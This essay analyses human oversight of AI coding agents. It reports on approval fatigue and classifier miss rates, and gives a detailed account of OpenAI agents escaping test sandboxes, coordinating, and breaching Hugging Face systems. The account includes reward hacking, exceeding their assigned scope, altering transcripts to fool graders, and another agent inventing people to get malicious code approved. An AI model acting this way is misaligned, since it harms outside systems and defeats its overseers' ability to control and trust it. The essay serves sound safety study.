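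Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change mainly with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue matters, but it is not the main problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

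Testers also added little as a second check. They had refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic had a product to promote. The testers were also not risking their own files, and programmers might be more careful with their own work. In real use, programmers approve 97% of requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness because most requests are harmless, but a quarter of interactive sessions also start with the permission checks switched off. Users reject 39% of plans, however, which suggests that people oversee an agent better when it asks them fewer and larger questions.

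However, an agent can carry out a sound plan incorrectly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which cites Mitchell's paper, reports three studies of people supervising a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In the first, twelve employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks at once. Working with the agent, they got the savings from annual aquarium passes wrong in ten of twelve attempts and a list of tuna recipes wrong in five of ten. One participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the shopping cart, though the browser showed two.

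For the last study, the researchers built an interface that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve new participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These figures are rough because the group was so small. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues still expect human review to remain necessary, partly because users change their minds about what counts as a correct result while the agent works. They also cite earlier studies in which agents did better with human help than alone.

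Two readers posted long, chatbot-generated critiques on the paper's Hugging Face page. Neither is expert criticism, but someone replied to one of them, "It's wrong, but it's plausible", and said the reader had just proved the paper's point about misplaced trust by trusting the text enough to publish it.

The findings on oversight count against semi-autonomous agents whose safety depends on a user clicking "approve". They weaken the paper's security argument less, because it relies on limits that a developer sets in advance and that work equally well on the first command and the fiftieth. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* uses the same idea to argue against the fear that people will have to give up control because agents work too fast for them. Claude Code, for example, can access only the folder it is working in, so it can't read the user's email,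 and the user can let it edit files in that folder without approving each change.

An automated classifier is a weaker protection than such a limit, because it has to classify each action and sometimes gets one wrong. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it, but it still missed 7% of the test attacks. Those were deliberately hard cases, and Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a rate for ordinary use. But an attacker who could make ten independent attempts, each with a 7% chance of success, would get at least one past the classifier about half the time ($1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 0.52$). Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service.

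## What agents in use and in tests have done since

In early 2026, most agent actions in Anthropic's own traffic appeared to carry little risk and be easy to undo. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model classified 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on the company's models. A person seemed to be involved in about 73% of the calls, and 0.8% (about 8,000) seemed irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The 73% is uncertain because the model classified each call in isolation. It could miss a person who checked the agent's work afterwards, and it couldn't tell whether the people it did count were paying attention.

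In Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, people hand over more control as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

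The longest turns are also getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The cutoff rose steadily, without jumps when new models came out, so users' habits probably account for part of the increase.

None of this tests the paper's claim that risk grows with autonomy, because people choose which jobs to give agents. The Claude model also scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10. Routine health checks on computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. If people let agents act autonomously mainly on harmless jobs, autonomous agents will have a good record even if autonomy makes any given job more dangerous. Rare, serious failures can also be missed in averages,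 and use is growing fast. Anthropic later reported that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The case most relevant to the paper happened at Hugging Face, where it was written. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was testing the agents in sandboxes it believed were closed. The two main accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning text the models write before they act.

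The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw offered no way in. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

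OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they shared an internal service for installing software, and some began leaving messages there. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into their targets, and they could have submitted those flags for full marks. But they assumed in their reasoning that a grader would read the transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated, and they set out to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI ran no such check. METR used an AI classifier to examine 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The classifier found an interest in the scoring in 97 of them and the motive of finding solutions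 to the tasks in 89. OpenAI gives more weight to the second motive, which is simpler.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from having access to one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. One agent modified a private repository, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to the news site The Decoder.

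People had several chances to stop this earlier. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent in a training run using an earlier message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm went off, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. The responders took the service offline, fixed the vulnerability they knew about, and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

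Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after agents had also taken over part of its own research infrastructure. It then stopped the tests, and within days it had shut down the main model involved. So OpenAI had the kind of override that the paper recommends, and it worked when staff used it. For 55 days after the first sighting, the people in charge had not understood what they were seeing. (A large group of agents, including the leading attackers, had stopped all at once early on 12 July. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was.)

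### What the paper foresaw

The case closely fits the paper's prediction that agents that write and run code would cause security breaches their developers had not foreseen. These agents exploited flaws that even the software's makers hadn't known about. The case also fits the paper's concern about actions that are harmless one at a time. The first message OpenAI traced, from 12 May, was a request for a missing file.

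An agent that treats any text it finds as a possible order can evidently be hijacked without a human attacker. Unlike in the white-text invoice example, nobody planted instructions for these agents to find. They read requests and assignments from other agents and acted on them. In METR's sample of 100, the classifier listed a direct assignment or division of labour among the motives of 25.

Human oversight depends on the record of what an agent did, and the case also weakens that safeguard. Agents developed ways to make a transcript show a different result from the real one, again to satisfy the imagined grader. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found altered results in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave it. These alterations were small, obvious trials, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

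These agents were fully autonomous under both of the paper's wordings, because they wrote and ran new code and did so beyond limits that OpenAI had set in advance. It became clear only afterwards that they had exceeded those limits. On 7 July OpenAI had just repaired its sandbox and could have described the agents, in good faith, as semi-autonomous. The day before it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI had described another containment failure, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted.

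This is a problem for a ban based on the stricter wording, because developers learn whether an agent can exceed its limits largely by building and testing it, and here the test itself caused the harm. A developer could first try the agent on a network with no route to anyone else's systems, but OpenAI thought it had done roughly that.

### Cooperation, obedience or bad engineering

Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* (2026) that he was frightened because the agents communicated and acted selflessly. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result. Clark fears that AI systems will coordinate better and faster than people.

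The transcripts support him in part. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and together they reached results that METR thinks no single agent of that ability would have reached. But some of the volunteers had already given up on their own tasks, so they had little to lose. The classifier found the aim of helping other agents in only 21 of the 100 attackers. Coordination was also often poor. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, so the cooperation came at least partly from training. The cooperation still shows a gap in the paper's scale, which grades the code of a single program and puts 700 cooperating agents on the same level as one.

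Enrique Fernández-Macías argues in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (2026) that the same events show obedience. He defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and tests for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. These agents kept working at absurd tasks, so he concludes that they had no goals of their own and that responsibility stays with the people who set the tasks. A few agents declined to join the attack. He attributes this to statistical variation because the same models joined in other runs. But no system could pass his test if every refusal were counted as statistical variation.

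"Obedience" is also only partly accurate. The instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw, and the agents broke that rule to get a passing score. One wrote in its reasoning, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Still, Fernández-Macías is right that people had assigned the underlying goal. Adewumi and colleagues draw the line at AI that develops its own objectives, so a ban based on their line would not clearly have covered these agents.

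Vivek Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, blames engineering more than the models. He argues that an agent should never be able to rewrite the record of its own actions, and that ordinary monitoring of network traffic should have caught the problem. The alarm of 27 June partly supports him, though monitoring did work that day and people failed in what they did next. Engineering also doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI found that its main model had probed systems outside its task increasingly often during one of its training runs, and that the training had rewarded this when it led to a correct result. A better sandbox would have contained the probing, but the model would still have had the tendency to do it.

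The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, objects to the alarm. He thinks commentators repeated the industry's advertising about how powerful its products are, when the agents had only coordinated as instructed in a poorly restricted environment. The poor restrictions are hard to dispute, but METR reports that OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and that many of the agents acknowledged in writing that the attack was out of bounds.

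Higgins's point about the limits of the evidence is better supported. OpenAI set the period that METR could investigate, and the two agreed to leave out how well the safeguards had worked. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts, and warned that the model's summaries might be too favorable to the agents.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of "rogue" agents can also shift blame away from a company's decisions. They wrote while a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the incident. Mitchell and colleagues' thesis avoids that problem because it is about what developers should do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded differently from his company's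 ethicists. In a statement that Axios quoted, he praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and called for broad access to AI for defenders. Wider access might help the next victim, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should build such agents.

Ethan Mollick, who studies how people work with AI, proposes in One Useful Thing a separate "facilitator" agent that would bring people in to give approval, contribute expertise or add variety to the ideas, or simply because a decision is interesting. In all its transcripts of the OpenAI agents, METR found at most six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. One noted that there was no user to tell, which was true because the test was meant to run without people. But other agents recognised that they were out of bounds and carried on. Letting the model decide when to ask for approval is therefore not enough, and the program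 around it has to make it ask.

Even requiring an agent to get a person's approval can fail if the agent tries to manipulate that person. Mollick describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, internet access, so no sandbox failed. The agent submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project. A human maintainer had to approve the code, so the agent invented people to argue for it. Someone noticed, and no harm followed.

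### The same model with more or less freedom

OpenAI made two comparisons that varied an agent's freedom and kept its task the same, which comes close to a direct test of the paper's thesis. In the ExploitGym runs, agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. This fits the paper's view that risk rises by degrees. However, an agent that works longer has more chances to do anything, including solve its task, so the result does not show that each hour of work became riskier.

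After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding program that OpenAI uses in its products, the rate could be less than a hundredth of the rate with the bare research set-up. An agent has to write and run code to attempt ExploitGym, so both versions would be at the top level in the paper's table. If the result holds up, risk can vary a hundredfold within that level. The result is preliminary, comes from a company with a commercial interest in it, and doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the program.

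A hundredfold drop may also be less reassuring when agents share what they find. It would have cut the 700 attackers to seven, and it took only one agent to find the first working Hugging Face credentials and one to get the first code running on the company's servers. But seven agents would have had far fewer others to help them, and the test does not show how far they would have got.

The choice of model may also have mattered. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is of comparable size. Without the number of agents launched on each model, these shares don't show whether agents on one model were more likely to join the attack. There is also no comparison with less autonomous agents on the same tasks. Limiting the agents to functions their developer had approved would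 very likely have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would very likely have kept them from taking ExploitGym too.
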